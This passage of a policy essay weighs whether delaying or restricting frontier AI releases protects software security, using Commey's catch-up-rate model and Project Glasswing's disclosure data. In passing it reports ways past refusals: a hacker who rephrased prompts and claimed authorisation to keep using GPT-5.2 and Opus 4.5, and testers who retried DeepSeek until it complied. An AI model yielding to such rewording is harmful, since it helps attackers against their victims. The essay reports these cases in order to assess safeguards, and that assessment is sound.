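The model also omits effects that outlast the lag. Attacks that withholding only postpones should not count towards *b*(*t*), and some benefits begin only when a restriction ends. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic delayed its latest model by six weeks to strengthen its safeguards, including the classifiers that detect misuse. If the work succeeds, much of the benefit will come after the release, when more people are using a better-protected model.

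Delay can also have lasting costs. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that holding models back from the public while developers use them internally widens the gap between what companies have and what everyone else understands. Its author expects delay to reduce misuse in the near term, is unsure about the next one to five years, and thinks the longer-term effect is probably bad. A count that stops at month *L* would include the near-term reduction in misuse but omit the later effects.

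Nobody knows *L* in advance, either. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company might extend its six-week delay if it was not satisfied by January, and developers have even less control over when rivals catch up. The average lag is enough to calculate the expected result when monthly rates are steady, but it can be misleading when they aren't. In the case where the benefit starts after three months, a lag that is equally likely to be one month or seven averages four months. A lag of exactly four months gives a net loss of 14, but a one-month lag gives a loss of 6 and a seven-month lag a loss of 2, so the expected loss is only 4.

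Commey deals with several of these problems by giving attackers and defenders separate, random waiting times and adding a one-time loss for open-weight releases, since nobody can recall the copies. The inputs are illustrative, and which policy ranks best depends heavily on the range of input values allowed.

Unfairness may not depend on how much someone loses. If a developer turns a researcher away for an arbitrary reason, the researcher may have a legitimate complaint even if an adequate substitute is available the same day and *c*(*t*) is zero.

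## What if attackers catch up faster than excluded users?

Some people have more ways around a restriction than others. A state agency may be able to steal a withheld model's parameters, copy its abilities through distillation or buy access through an intermediary. A volunteer who maintains open-source software usually has to wait until somebody publishes an alternative. Commey therefore gives each group its own waiting time instead of using a single lag for everyone, and finds that withholding can delay defenders for longer than it delays the most capable attackers.

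### Three groups and four policies

Commey's first group, sophisticated adversaries, includes governments and organised criminals with the means to pursue a substitute. The second group, opportunistic attackers, lacks those means and grows when a capability becomes cheap and easy to get. The third group, distributed defenders, are the many independent maintainers and organisations that protect software and networks. Most of them are excluded users when a developer withholds a model.

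The developer chooses among four policies. Under controlled access, it keeps the model on its own servers or admits only certain users, with no end date. Under a defender-first window, selected defenders get the model immediately and everyone can download it after a set time. Under the other two policies, the developer publishes the weights on the first day, with either default safeguards or minimal restrictions. Commey assumes that the default safeguards prevent 62% of opportunistic misuse and make the model 13% less useful for defence, but that sophisticated adversaries can remove them.

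Three of the four policies end with published weights. Controlled access covers both a hosted model sold to everyone, such as Fable 5.2, and one limited to vetted users, such as Mythos 5.2. The analysis therefore fits a developer deciding whether to publish weights better than one deciding whom to accept as a customer.

Under controlled access, each group finds an adequate substitute at a constant rate, *λ*, so its chance of finding one next week is the same whether it has waited a day or two years. The average wait is 1/*λ* years, and the probability of still having no substitute after *t* years is e^(−*λt*). Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 a year for adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, which give average waits of about 13 and 17 months. Because the waits are random, defenders would still find a substitute first 42% of the time.

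When a group has several independent routes to a substitute, the rates of those routes add up, which is one reason to expect well-resourced attackers to be faster. They may also try harder, since in Commey's account of what sets these rates, a group puts more effort into finding a substitute if it values the capability more or can search more easily.

### The time each group loses

If a group gets a substitute after *T* years and keeps it, the time it spends with the capability, discounted at a rate *ρ*, is

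∫_*T*^∞ e^(−*ρt*) d*t* = e^(−*ρT*)/*ρ*.

For a constant rate *λ*, the average value of e^(−*ρT*) is *λ*/(*λ* + *ρ*). The expected discounted time with the capability is therefore

*A* = *λ*/(*ρ*(*λ* + *ρ*)).

Commey uses a discount rate of 0.35, so access a year from now counts about 70% as much as access today. At that rate, adversaries have the capability for 2.09 discounted years and defenders for 1.90. Since discounted access time (*A*) rises with the rate of finding substitutes (*λ*), withholding leaves adversaries with more discounted access time than defenders exactly when adversaries find substitutes faster.

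A group that had the model from the first day would have it for 1/*ρ*, or 2.86, discounted years. Subtracting *A* from this gives the time lost to withholding, which simplifies to 1/(*λ* + *ρ*). Adversaries lose 0.77 discounted years and defenders lose 0.95.

We can test the equal-shrinkage claim with the same formula. If diffusion speeds up and both rates double, the adversaries' loss falls by 42% and the defenders' by 40%, which is almost equal even though one group catches up faster than the other. But if only the adversaries' rate doubles, their loss falls by 42% and the defenders' loss does not change, so the restriction protects much less while burdening defenders just as much.

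A price cut that lets anybody rent a capable model helps most groups catch up faster. An open-weight model that needs a large cluster, as Kimi K3 does, mainly helps groups that can afford one.

### What release adds by a certain date

Total time can hide who has the capability when it matters. Under controlled access, a group already has a substitute at time *t* with probability 1 − e^(−*λt*). Publishing the weights raises that probability to 1. If the capability is worth *q* to the group, release therefore adds

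*q* × e^(−*λt*).

With *q* equal to 1 for both groups, release adds 0.39 for adversaries and 0.50 for defenders after one year, and 0.15 and 0.25 after two years. Defenders catch up more slowly, so they gain more from release at every date, and the ratio of their gain to the adversaries' gain grows over time.

In Commey's own baseline, the capability is somewhat more useful to adversaries (*q* = 1.10) than to defenders (*q* = 0.95). With those values, release helps adversaries more at any date in the first seven months and defenders more after that. A developer worried about the next six months and one worried about the next two years could therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same rates.

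Two further examples in the paper reverse the lesson more sharply. In one, adversaries find substitutes at a rate of 0.2 a year (an average wait of five years) and defenders at 1.5 a year (eight months). If the capability is equally useful to both groups, release adds 0.82 for adversaries after a year but only 0.22 for defenders, most of whom already have a substitute by then.

Vetting could let excluded defenders catch up before attackers do, because it gives defenders a route to access that attackers lack. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) reports that OpenAI expanded its trusted-access scheme to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. These may include people Anthropic has turned away. A criminal group would have to pass the checks under false pretenses or find another source.

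In the other example, adversaries catch up much faster than defenders, at a rate of 2 a year against 0.5, but the capability is five times as useful to them. Release adds 0.68 to adversaries after a year and 0.61 to defenders. After about 13 months, the adversaries' speed outweighs the difference in usefulness and release adds more to defenders, but a great deal of harm could happen before then.

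In biology, attackers may gain more than defenders from broad access. In a July 2026 statement on open-weight models, Anthropic disputed the idea that such access necessarily helps defenders more. It worried that capable models might let someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials, while developing and delivering a defence would take years. Anthropic sells closed models, so it has a commercial interest in the question, but it proposed settling it by testing models before release rather than banning open weights.

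### When release overtakes control

Commey also derives a threshold at which publishing the weights becomes better than controlled access. In the simplest version of the model, adversaries do a fixed amount of harm each year once they have the capability, and defenders prevent a fixed amount once they have it. The model also includes opportunistic misuse, the wider benefits of access and a one-time loss for copies that nobody can recall.

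Suppose first that adversaries have no other source. Release then causes all the harm they can do, and controlled access may be well ahead. Let *θ* be the size of its lead divided by the discounted total of that harm. As adversaries find substitutes faster, controlled access prevents less of the harm and its lead shrinks. Release overtakes it when *λ*/(*λ* + *ρ*), the share of discounted time in which adversaries would have the capability anyway, exceeds *θ*. The threshold rate is

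*λ*\* = *ρθ*/(1 − *θ*).

At Commey's illustrative rate of 0.95 a year, the adversaries' share is 73%. If *θ* were 0.6, the threshold would be 0.53 a year, which is below that rate, so release would be better. If *θ* were 0.9, the threshold would be 3.15 a year, and controlled access would remain better unless adversaries found substitutes in less than four months on average.

There may be no threshold. When *θ* is 1 or more, because opportunistic misuse or the harm from copies that can't be recalled is very high, controlled access is better however fast adversaries catch up. When *θ* is zero or less, release is better even if adversaries have no other route to the capability.

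The threshold is also calculated with the defenders' rate held fixed. If excluded defenders, such as hospital security teams, catch up faster, controlled access harms them less, which weakens the case for release. The argument that "others will have it soon" therefore supports release when the others are hostile states, but not when they are these defenders.

In the extreme case, the attacker is a state that already has an equivalent model. Withholding another does not limit what it can do with one, though defenders may still lose a useful tool. The only remaining reasons to control access are to prevent misuse by other people and to avoid the lasting damage that publishing the weights might do.

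### Opportunistic attackers

Opportunists have few other routes to the capability, so Commey sets their catch-up rate, *λ*, close to zero. The factor e^(−*λt*) therefore stays close to 1, and release gives them nearly the full value of the capability whenever it happens. In the baseline, opportunistic misuse reduces welfare by 0.62 units a year if the weights are released with minimal restrictions, 0.24 with default safeguards and 0.02 under controlled access. These amounts don't change when governments and criminal organisations catch up. Diffusion among sophisticated adversaries can therefore remove most of the protection that withholding provides against them without weakening its protection against opportunists.

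Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) consider a similar defence of restriction in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*. Getting dangerous results from a weak model takes expertise, mostly in building the software around it, so a typical attacker without access to a frontier model may achieve very little. They accept that this barrier is real for the median attacker but call it largely irrelevant to state-aligned groups and organised crime, which policymakers are chiefly trying to stop. They add that anyone can reuse such software once its makers publish it. They still consider restriction necessary but not sufficient.

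Their reply is convincing against a policy meant only to stop states. But a restriction can be worthwhile for a reason its supporters didn't give. If amateurs would cause much of the additional harm, a measure that stops them could still prevent much of it, even if it barely slows a state.

Evidence on how much AI helps amateurs is mixed. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) reports a trial, commissioned by AISI, in which 157 participants attempted three simulated attacks and half of the participants had AI tools. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among people with technical skills. Hardly anyone completed the harder ones with or without AI, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. The models dated from 2025, before Mythos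 Preview, and could not carry out a whole network attack alone. The trial suggests that novices may gain more than skilled users do, but it did not test how much a novice would gain from a model that needs little help.

*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a low-skilled hacker who broke into at least 14 companies using Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, often with vague prompts. The hacker was careless enough to edit a CV on the server used for the attacks. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its usage rules and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and each time the hacker was able to continue by using milder wording and claiming authorisation. Uren thinks the same hacker could now carry out the attacks with an open-weight model on a local machine, and concludes that keeping dangerous models from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle".

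The case doesn't fully support that conclusion, because the hacker used models that were on general sale and that nobody had tried to withhold. The attacks show that some opportunists already have models good enough for routine break-ins, which a restriction on Mythos-class models does little to prevent. The restriction may still keep them from carrying out harder attacks that older models cannot complete. The case also casts doubt on the 62% deterrence that Commey assumes for safeguards, although one hacker's success doesn't show how many others gave up. In the trial, half of the participants with AI met refusals, and 40% of those needed at least three further attempts, so refusals did slow people down.

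### When one release reaches everybody

Commey treats the groups' waiting times as independent. In practice, the release of an open-weight model can end the wait for adversaries, defenders and opportunists on the same day.

Suppose the publication of an equivalent open-weight model adds 0.5 to each group's annual rate of catching up. Theft and distillation add the other 0.45 for adversaries, and vetting schemes add the other 0.20 for defenders. The total rates remain 0.95 and 0.70, so the average waits and the time each group loses don't change. But the groups now catch up on the same day 43% of the time, and the expected period in which adversaries have the capability and defenders lack it falls from 0.45 discounted years to 0.29. If such gaps do the most damage, treating the waits as independent exaggerates the danger of unequal catch-up.

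Opportunists would also have a rate of 0.5 instead of zero. They would then lose 1.18 discounted years to withholding, less than half of the 2.86 they would lose under Commey's assumption that they never find a substitute. That is still more than defenders (0.95) or sophisticated adversaries (0.77) would lose.

Safeguards on the published model might delay some opportunists, though probably not many. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusals by retrying a few times.

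Commey also tested delays of up to nine months between the publication of weights and their effective use, to allow for slow adoption. At the baseline values, immediate release with safeguards beat the defender-first window only if defenders began using the model effectively before sophisticated adversaries did.

### The simulation

In the full model, large gaps between attackers and defenders are disproportionately harmful. At the baseline values, a defender-first window of 1.72 years scores best of the four policies, at −1.067 units of welfare, followed closely by safeguarded open weights (−1.112), then controlled access (−1.459) and minimally restricted weights (−1.955). Commey capped the window at two years and warns against treating the 1.72-year figure as a recommendation.

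Commey then tried 2,048 combinations of values for thirteen inputs. Safeguarded open weights were best in 43.6% of them, the defender-first window in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimally restricted weights in 6.8%. These shares measure how much of a chosen set of assumptions favours each policy, not the probability that it is best. Controlled access's share fell to 7.7% with narrower ranges for the inputs and rose to 32.3% with wider ones, almost level with safeguarded open weights at 33.4%.

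The variation within the main set is more informative. For each input, the table shows the share of combinations in which controlled access was best when that input was in the lowest or highest quarter of its range.

| Input | Lowest quarter | Highest quarter |
|---|---|---|
| How fast adversaries find substitutes | 25.3% | 12.9% |
| Harm from opportunistic attackers | 2.5% | 38.2% |
| Wider benefits of release, such as privacy and competition | 31.5% | 6.5% |
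| Cost of failures under control, such as a breach at the developer | 25.8% | 12.7% |

Faster adversaries roughly halve the share, but opportunistic misuse has a much larger effect. Knowing only that hostile states will soon catch up is therefore not enough to judge whether controlled access is worthwhile, because that depends most on opportunistic misuse.

The ranges leave out some fast-moving cases. Even in the widest set, defenders' average wait is at least eight months, longer than AISI's lag of four to seven months in hacking ability. Shorter waits for defenders would favor controlled access by reducing its main drawback. Commey also fixes the reach of defensive work at 0.18 under controlled access and 1.00 under open release. A developer that vetted many defenders quickly might do considerably better than 0.18.

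### What the real rates might be

Commey lists six unmeasured quantities that the model needs. They include how long each group takes to find an adequate substitute, how much harm opportunists would do, and how often a developer's controls block legitimate defensive work, as they did when Hugging Face investigated a break-in in July. AISI's lag doesn't measure the first of these, because an attacker might steal a model before any rival releases one, while a small defender might need another year to get the rival's model running.

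Project Glasswing provides some evidence about defenders. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compares the launch partners and IBM with technology firms, mostly Chinese, whose access Anthropic's terms ruled out. Firms with Mythos Preview more than doubled the software flaws they disclosed relative to the excluded firms, an increase of about 36 per firm each month. The Chinese firms could use models from DeepSeek, Z.ai and others, but their disclosures did not rise comparably, so those models were apparently not adequate substitutes for this work in the first months after the launch. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic chose the firms and the Chinese ones operate under different disclosure rules.

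Independent researchers, who earn money by reporting flaws in other companies' software, fared differently. After the launch, those who had previously worked only on the Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there but about two and a half times as many in other vendors' code. They were no less likely to remain active. They still did useful work without the model, though lacking it changed where they could compete. Their income may have fallen, but Mosk's data don't show whether it did.

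There is no comparable public record for attackers, who have good reason to hide what they have. Evidence from the chip market suggests that money can overcome restrictions. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a US case in which a network smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips in about seven months. Defenders in poorer countries have fewer options. The paper also cites a study that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the graphics chips used for AI. Elsewhere, a defender may have to run a weaker model or send confidential data abroad.

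These examples make it plausible that some adversaries catch up before many excluded users do, but they don't establish Commey's rates, or even which rate is higher, for any particular model. A single rate for all defenders also lumps together a bank that can buy its way into several vetting schemes and a volunteer who can't get into any. A developer could learn more by asking each group it turns away what they use instead and how long it took to get it.

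### A model in which attackers cannot catch up

The answer can change completely depending on what we assume about attackers' other sources of AI capabilities. Landolt and colleagues assume that attackers stay one generation behind until the developer releases its new AI system, which rules out attackers catching up through theft, leaks or rival developers. Their model also has only one defender, so it cannot represent some defenders being shut out while others have access.

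On these assumptions, giving the defender temporary exclusive access was best in 80% to 95% of runs, depending on the models compared. When both sides received each new model at the same time, moving from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview raised the frequency of attacks from 0.27 to 0.34 and left the defender hardly better off. Attackers need fewer steps to build an exploit than defenders need to build, test and distribute a fix, so equal improvements in speed did not remove the attackers' advantage.

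Commey's defender-first window won far less often, but the two results are not directly comparable. Landolt and colleagues do not include indefinite defender-only access as an option, and their embargo denies the model to both sides. The larger difference is that Commey's adversaries can obtain a substitute during the window. If adversaries obtained one 12 weeks into the 24-week delay that Landolt and colleagues recommend for Mythos Preview, the defender's advantage would end then, but anyone still excluded would wait another 12 weeks.

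## What can defenders finish before others catch up?

A head start of 12 or 24 weeks protects only the software that defenders repair in that time. To repair a flaw, they have to find it, verify that it is real, report it to whoever maintains the software, get a fix written, and get users to install it. If attackers catch up after the fix is written but before a hospital installs it, the hospital is still open to attack. Once installed, the fix keeps protecting the hospital against that attack long after the head start ends.

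AI has sped up finding software flaws far more than verifying, reporting or fixing them. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that language models found under 20% of the flaws in the CyberGym benchmark at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026. By May, Anthropic was writing that its models found flaws so easily that the pace of software security now depended on how quickly people could verify, report and fix them.

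### The chance of finishing in time

Commey calculates how likely a defender with early access is to finish in time. The defender has to get its protection working before adversaries find a substitute, and also before the developer releases the model to everyone, at time *τ*. As before, the chance that adversaries still have no substitute at time *t* is e^(−*λt*). If the defender also finishes at a constant rate, *μ*, the chance that it does so in a short interval d*t* at that time is *μ*e^(−*μt*) d*t*. Multiplying the two and adding up the results over the whole window gives

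∫₀^*τ* *μ*e^(−*μt*) e^(−*λt*) d*t* = *μ*/(*μ* + *λ*) × (1 − e^(−(*μ* + *λ*)*τ*)).

The first factor, *μ*/(*μ* + *λ*), is the chance that the defender would beat the adversaries if there were no release date. The second is the chance that the defender or an adversary has finished by the release date.

In one of Commey's examples, the defender needs two years on average (*μ* = 0.5) and adversaries need three months (*λ* = 4). A one-year window gives the defender only about an 11% chance of finishing before adversaries catch up. The first three months contribute 7.5 percentage points of that chance and the remaining nine months only 3.5. Extending the window to two years would add about a tenth of a point, and even with unlimited time the defender would succeed only one time in nine. Doubling the defender's speed would raise the chance to 20%.

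Commey's baseline is more favorable to defenders. Commey assumes that defenders take about five months on average to finish and adversaries about 13 to catch up, so defenders finish first within a six-month window 60% of the time and within a one-year window 70% of the time. The formula describes a single representative defender and leaves out fixes that don't work, uneven installation and leaks from people with early access. Commey also assumes that selected defenders have less than half the reach that all defenders would have after an open release (0.48 against 1.00), so even a successful head start leaves a lot of software unprotected.

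Software security has long used windows like this. By convention, someone who discovers a flaw waits 90 days before publishing it, or about 45 days after a patch appears if that comes sooner, so that the vendor can write a fix and users can install it. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) examined how long this protected period should be. Commey points out that the selected defenders' race against adversaries who might obtain an equivalent model has the same structure as the vendor's race against other people who might discover the same flaw.

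The older analysis is more realistic in one respect, because Arora and colleagues recognise that the length of the protected period affects how quickly the vendor writes the patch and how good it is, whereas Commey treats the defender's speed as fixed. If a company puts off repairs because it has a year to do them, a longer window protects less than the formula implies. A company that knows rivals are six months away can move engineers onto the work, but a volunteer with no spare evenings can't work faster, except perhaps by writing a worse patch.

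### What Project Glasswing fixed in open-source software

Project Glasswing is the best available test of what defenders can do with a head start. By 22 May 2026, about six weeks after the launch, Anthropic had reported 530 flaws of high or critical severity to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75 of them. Anthropic said the number was low because most reports were still within the 90-day window, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and maintainers already had too much to do. Some had asked Anthropic to slow down.

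In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026) was suspicious of the figures. He found it odd that so few flaws had patches and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing details. Anthropic explained that publishing details of an unpatched flaw would help attackers. That is a good reason to keep any one flaw secret, but the secrecy also kept outsiders from checking the totals for months.

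Anthropic (2026) later reported on its public dashboard that by 2 November its models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws in open-source software. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 6,009. Anthropic had sent 5,087 reports to 680 projects, whose maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 of the reports and released fixes for 629.

The pace of repair did improve. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) quotes May totals of 1,596 reports and 97 fixes for flaws of every severity. The share of reports with a fix then doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number still waiting for one tripled from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500. The totals are not perfectly comparable, because Anthropic stopped counting some duplicate and withdrawn reports in November.

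An open-weight model with similar capabilities, by Anthropic's standard, had arrived by late September. Open-source maintainers had therefore not fixed most of the reported flaws when defenders lost their head start, at least over attackers able to run that model. Users also may not have installed the fixes that were released, according to the dashboard's notes.

Even the number of fixes is disputed. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, compared the dashboard with Anthropic's public ledger, which lists each finding Anthropic has reported or plans to report. In September, Garrity counted 202 entries marked as fixed, while the dashboard gave 421. The gap had widened by November, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

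| 2026 | Candidate flaws | Fixed, according to Anthropic's dashboard | Fixed, according to VulnCheck's count of the ledger |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | 23,019 | 97 | – |
| September | 26,153 | 421 | 202 |
| November | 37,966 | 629 | 217 |

Anthropic has not publicly explained the difference. It had not answered questions about the November count when *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) was published. Timing could explain part of the difference, since Anthropic updates the ledger in occasional batches and hides most details of a finding until its disclosure window closes, which may be weeks after the patch. VulnCheck sells its own data on software flaws, so it has a commercial interest in showing that other companies' data is unreliable, but anyone can repeat its count.

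VulnCheck's comparison of 217 fixes to 37,966 findings makes the maintainers look slower than they are, because Anthropic had not yet reported most of the candidate flaws to them. VulnCheck's count puts the fixes at about 4% of the reports Anthropic had sent, and the dashboard's count puts them at about 12%. Both shares are low for a project seven months old.

Ledger entries marked as duplicates rose from 2 to 1,670 between September and November. VulnCheck also seems to have misread this rise as a sign that other people were finding and fixing the flaws first. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a flaw that Anthropic itself had logged twice. Garrity's September post provides better evidence of rediscovery, identifying 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic told them.

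A fix also prevents an attack only if someone would have exploited the flaw. Of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws that VulnCheck credits Anthropic with finding, attackers are known to have exploited two. The fixes may have come in time, or attackers may have had easier ways in and would not have exploited the others anyway.

### Why repairs fall behind

When a model speeds up only the search for flaws, the queue at the next step gets longer. Between September and November, the number of candidate flaws grew by 11,813, while the dashboard's count of fixes grew by 208.

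The first queue is for verification. One of six outside firms, or sometimes Anthropic, reproduces each flaw and reassesses its severity. Someone then checks whether a fix already exists and writes a detailed report for the maintainer. In October Anthropic said that human capacity for this work was its bottleneck. In November more than 31,000 candidate flaws were still waiting for the firms to review them. If a project's flaw is among them, much of the head start is gone before its maintainers learn of it.

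Skipping human review moves the work to the maintainers. Anthropic's OSS Scanner, launched in October, sends reports without human review to projects that ask for them. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports through Glasswing. Poireault reports that Stenberg had analysed 34 by early November and found that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were of low severity. Outside firms, by contrast, confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, though that figure includes flaws that had already been reported and flaws that the maintainer is unlikely to fix. One project's experience can't establish the scanner's error rate, but every false report takes up time that a volunteer could have spent on a real one.

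Claude's severity ratings are of limited help to maintainers deciding what to fix first. Garrity found that among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude called 91.5% high or critical, compared with only 51.3% for the maintainers. A maintainer who receives 40 reports marked urgent still has to read most of them to find the 20 that matter.

Having AI write patches would reduce the backlog of patches waiting to be written, but somebody still has to review them. *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (The Hacker News, 2026) cites findings by the security companies 1Password and Veracode that AI-generated patches can introduce new weaknesses.

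In August, Anthropic also committed $35 million in credits to open-source security, partly for patching flaws in widely used projects and partly for automating the work (TNW, 2026). Its OSS Scanner service is less help to the projects in most trouble. *OSS Scanner* (2026) says that many projects are already overwhelmed and that the service is meant for those that can keep up with the serious reports they already receive.

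### Owners who fix their own code

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, made far more repairs in much less time. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* reports that version 150 of the browser fixed 271 flaws that the model had found, 180 of them in Mozilla's second-highest severity class. Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws across all its releases in April, compared with its usual 20 to 30 a month in 2025.

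Firefox is also open source, so public code explains little of the contrast with Glasswing's other open-source results. More than 100 people contributed code to the effort, many of them working long days. Mozilla also controls nearly the whole process. Its own staff can find a flaw, check it against known problems, write and test the patch, and ship it in the next release without waiting for anyone outside Mozilla to respond.

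Mozilla had started early, too. After fixing a first batch of flaws that Anthropic sent in February, its engineers built a system that used models to find flaws and prove each one with a working test case. They developed it with Claude Opus 4.6, a publicly available model, and connected it to their existing security bug process. When Mythos Preview became available, they only had to swap it in. Fixes had already risen to between 60 and 70 a month in February and March. Mozilla's April total therefore came from a prepared team using a better model, and a team starting from nothing on launch day would have taken much longer.

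Companies using a weaker model to fix their own code also worked quickly. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched Claude Security, a scanning tool for business customers, they used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws. The tool ran on Opus 4.7, which anyone could buy. Anthropic attributes the speed largely to the fact that a company can change its own code at once, while an open-source fix usually depends on volunteers and a coordinated disclosure process. These customers were fast because they had their own staff and controlled the code, so they would not have needed a head start to patch this many flaws.

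Glasswing's partners reported even larger numbers. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure for other companies, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them serious. One release from the security firm Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times the usual number of patches. Between April and July the partners verified at least 129,000 flaws, according to The Hacker News, compared with 5,500 from Anthropic's open-source scanning between April and October. The partners' figure comes from a survey of some of them and counts flaws found, not flaws fixed.

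A short lag therefore helps a well-staffed owner much more than a volunteer. The owner can start the day it gets access and ship repairs within weeks, while the volunteer may spend those weeks waiting for a verified report and then has to fit the repair around a job. Volunteers do gain something, since hundreds of projects now have reports they would not otherwise have had, but most of the benefit depends on repairs that take longer than the lag.

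### Two weeks for GLM-5.3

In August 2026, Z.ai said it would delay releasing GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks because the model was good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It planned to spend the time testing and strengthening the model's safeguards. Meanwhile, selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments, and open-source maintainers could ask to have a GLM model scan their code. Axios reports that Z.ai's models had by then found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, including some in the Linux kernel.

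Anthropic said in May that a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview also took two weeks to patch on average. A maintainer who received a verified report on the first day might therefore finish the patch just as the weights came out, leaving users no time to install it. The average may also be too low, because if it covers only completed patches, it leaves out the flaws that were taking longest.

The Glasswing figures give a rough idea of how much different groups could fix in two weeks. Between May and November, the dashboard's count of open-source fixes rose by about 45 every two weeks. Claude Security's customers patched about 1,400 flaws every two weeks. At the open-source rate, maintainers would have fixed less than a twentieth of Z.ai's serious findings before the weights were due. They may have fixed more if Z.ai had reported the flaws before announcing the delay, because they would have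 had more time.

At Commey's baseline rates, a two-week window gives a selected defender a 9% chance of finishing in time. A company with a system like Mozilla's could have a much better chance if it swapped in the new model and scanned its most exposed code first. But it would need to be one of Z.ai's partners, and under the announcement, everyone else would get a scan at most.

Organisations can also use two weeks for work that doesn't depend on any particular patch. In May, Anthropic advised them to tighten the default settings of networks, require a second proof of identity at login, and keep detailed logs so that staff can detect and investigate an intrusion. A hospital excluded from every early-access scheme can do some of this in that time if somebody tells it that the model is coming. Z.ai's announcement was useful because it gave that warning.

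### How protection builds up over time

Commey's formula makes protection build up fastest at the start because it treats a repair as a single event that is equally likely to happen on any day until it does. Real repairs take several steps, and Commey notes that a sequence of steps generally doesn't follow this pattern. Suppose repairs take five months on average. After one month, 18% would be complete if each were a single event with a constant rate, but only 0.4% if each consisted of five successive steps averaging a month each. After ten months, the five-step repairs would be ahead, with 97% complete compared with 86%.

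The same distinction affects what happens when the lag gets shorter. At each of five equal steps, the defender has to finish before adversaries find a substitute. If *x* is the defender's average total time divided by the adversaries' average wait, the defender's chance of getting through one step in time is 5/(5 + *x*), and its chance of completing the whole repair in time is

(5/(5 + *x*))⁵.

The table applies this to four defenders when the adversaries' average wait falls from 12 months to three, assuming the developer doesn't release the model before that wait ends. The defenders' times are invented.

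| Defender's average time for a repair | Chance of finishing first, 12-month wait | Chance of finishing first, 3-month wait | Fall in that chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 92% | 72% | 21% |
| 6 months | 62% | 19% | 70% |
| 12 months | 40% | 5% | 87% |
| 24 months | 19% | 1% | 95% |

If excluded users lose a steady amount each month and get their substitute on the same day as the adversaries, their losses fall by 75%. If costs and benefits shrank equally, the protection from withholding would also fall by 75%. It falls by only 21% for a defender who needs one month, so a shorter lag strengthens the case for withholding. For a defender who needs a year or more, it falls by more than 75%, which weakens the case.

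Which kind of defender matters more depends on which software attackers would target. If most of the danger lies in browsers and cloud services with large security teams, withholding a model for even a month or two may prevent a good deal of harm. But if it lies in small libraries that two or three volunteers maintain, the first months of a restriction may protect almost nobody, while excluded users lose all the benefits of access. In that case, a developer that expects others to catch up soon could do more good by paying people to verify reports and write patches than by withholding the model for a few more weeks.

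## What does delay achieve against attackers who can wait?

Suppose a gang wants to use a model like Mythos Preview to rob one particular bank. The developer withholds the model in April, and an equally capable open-weight model comes out in October. If neither the bank's defences nor the gang has changed by then, withholding has only postponed the theft. But a small charity that needs the model in April to get intruders out of its network can't wait until October, so its loss is permanent.

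This argument applies to attackers with a single plan or a fixed list of victims. But if a gang extorts a few new companies every month and could keep doing so indefinitely, a six-month delay permanently prevents six months of its crimes, because the gang will be busy with new victims by the time the delay ends. Harm from such a gang fits the steady monthly rate, *b*, in the simple formula for the value of withholding.

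### What waiting costs an attacker

Even a patient attacker runs risks by waiting. The target may fix its software, the police may discover the plan, members may leave, or a rival may rob the victim first. Suppose a plan survives each month with probability *s*. It then survives a lag of *L* months with probability *s*ᴸ, so withholding prevents this share of the harm:

1 − *s*ᴸ.

If each of the four risks independently has a 0.5% chance of ending the plan each month, *s* is about 0.98. A four-month lag then prevents about 8% of the harm, and a 12-month lag about 22%. The table shows how much these percentages change with *s*.

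| Chance that the plan survives each month | Harm prevented by a 12-month lag | Harm prevented by a 4-month lag | Fall in harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 11% | 4% | 65% |
| 0.98 | 22% | 8% | 64% |
| 0.90 | 72% | 34% | 52% |
| 0.70 | 99% | 76% | 23% |

Withholding is less useful at any lag when attackers are patient, but their patience alone doesn't refute the equal-shrinkage claim. When *s* is 0.98, cutting the lag from 12 months to four means that withholding prevents 64% less harm, while a steady monthly burden on excluded users shrinks by 67% in total.

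The claim fails when attackers are patient and users have deadlines. Suppose the gang's plan would do 100 units of harm, and the charity loses 6 units however short the lag is. Withholding prevents 21.5 units of harm if the lag is 12 months, 7.8 if it is four months, and 5.9 if it is three months, at which point withholding does slightly more harm than good.

The formula may overstate prevention, because a gang that loses one target can often pick another.

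### How long secret flaws last

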